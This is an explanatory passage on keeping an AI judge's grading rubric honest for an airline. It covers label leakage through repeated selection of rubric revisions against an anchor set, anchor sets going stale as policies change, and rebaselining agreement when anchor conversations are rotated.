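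Labels can leak even if the writer never sees them, because every decision to accept or reject a revision reveals a little about them. Suppose the model proposes 20 revisions that are no better than the current rubric, and each changes ten anchor verdicts at random. The best of the 20 will look about 3 points better on average. If the airline adopts it and repeats the process, agreement on the anchor set can keep rising while the rubric gets no better. A second labelled set, used only a few times a year, would expose this.

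Anchor sets also become outdated. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* notes that exam questions can change in difficulty as teaching changes or students become familiar with them. An anchor set built before the airline offered group bookings can't show how the rubric handles them, and a new refund policy will make some labels wrong until staff correct them.

The airline can replace a quarter of the anchor set every few months, keeping some old conversations in case an old failure returns. Each time, the judge should grade both the old and new sets with the same rubric. If agreement is 85% on the old set and 81% on the new one, the 4-point difference comes from the conversations and their labels. The airline can then measure later versions against 81% without counting those 4 points as drift.
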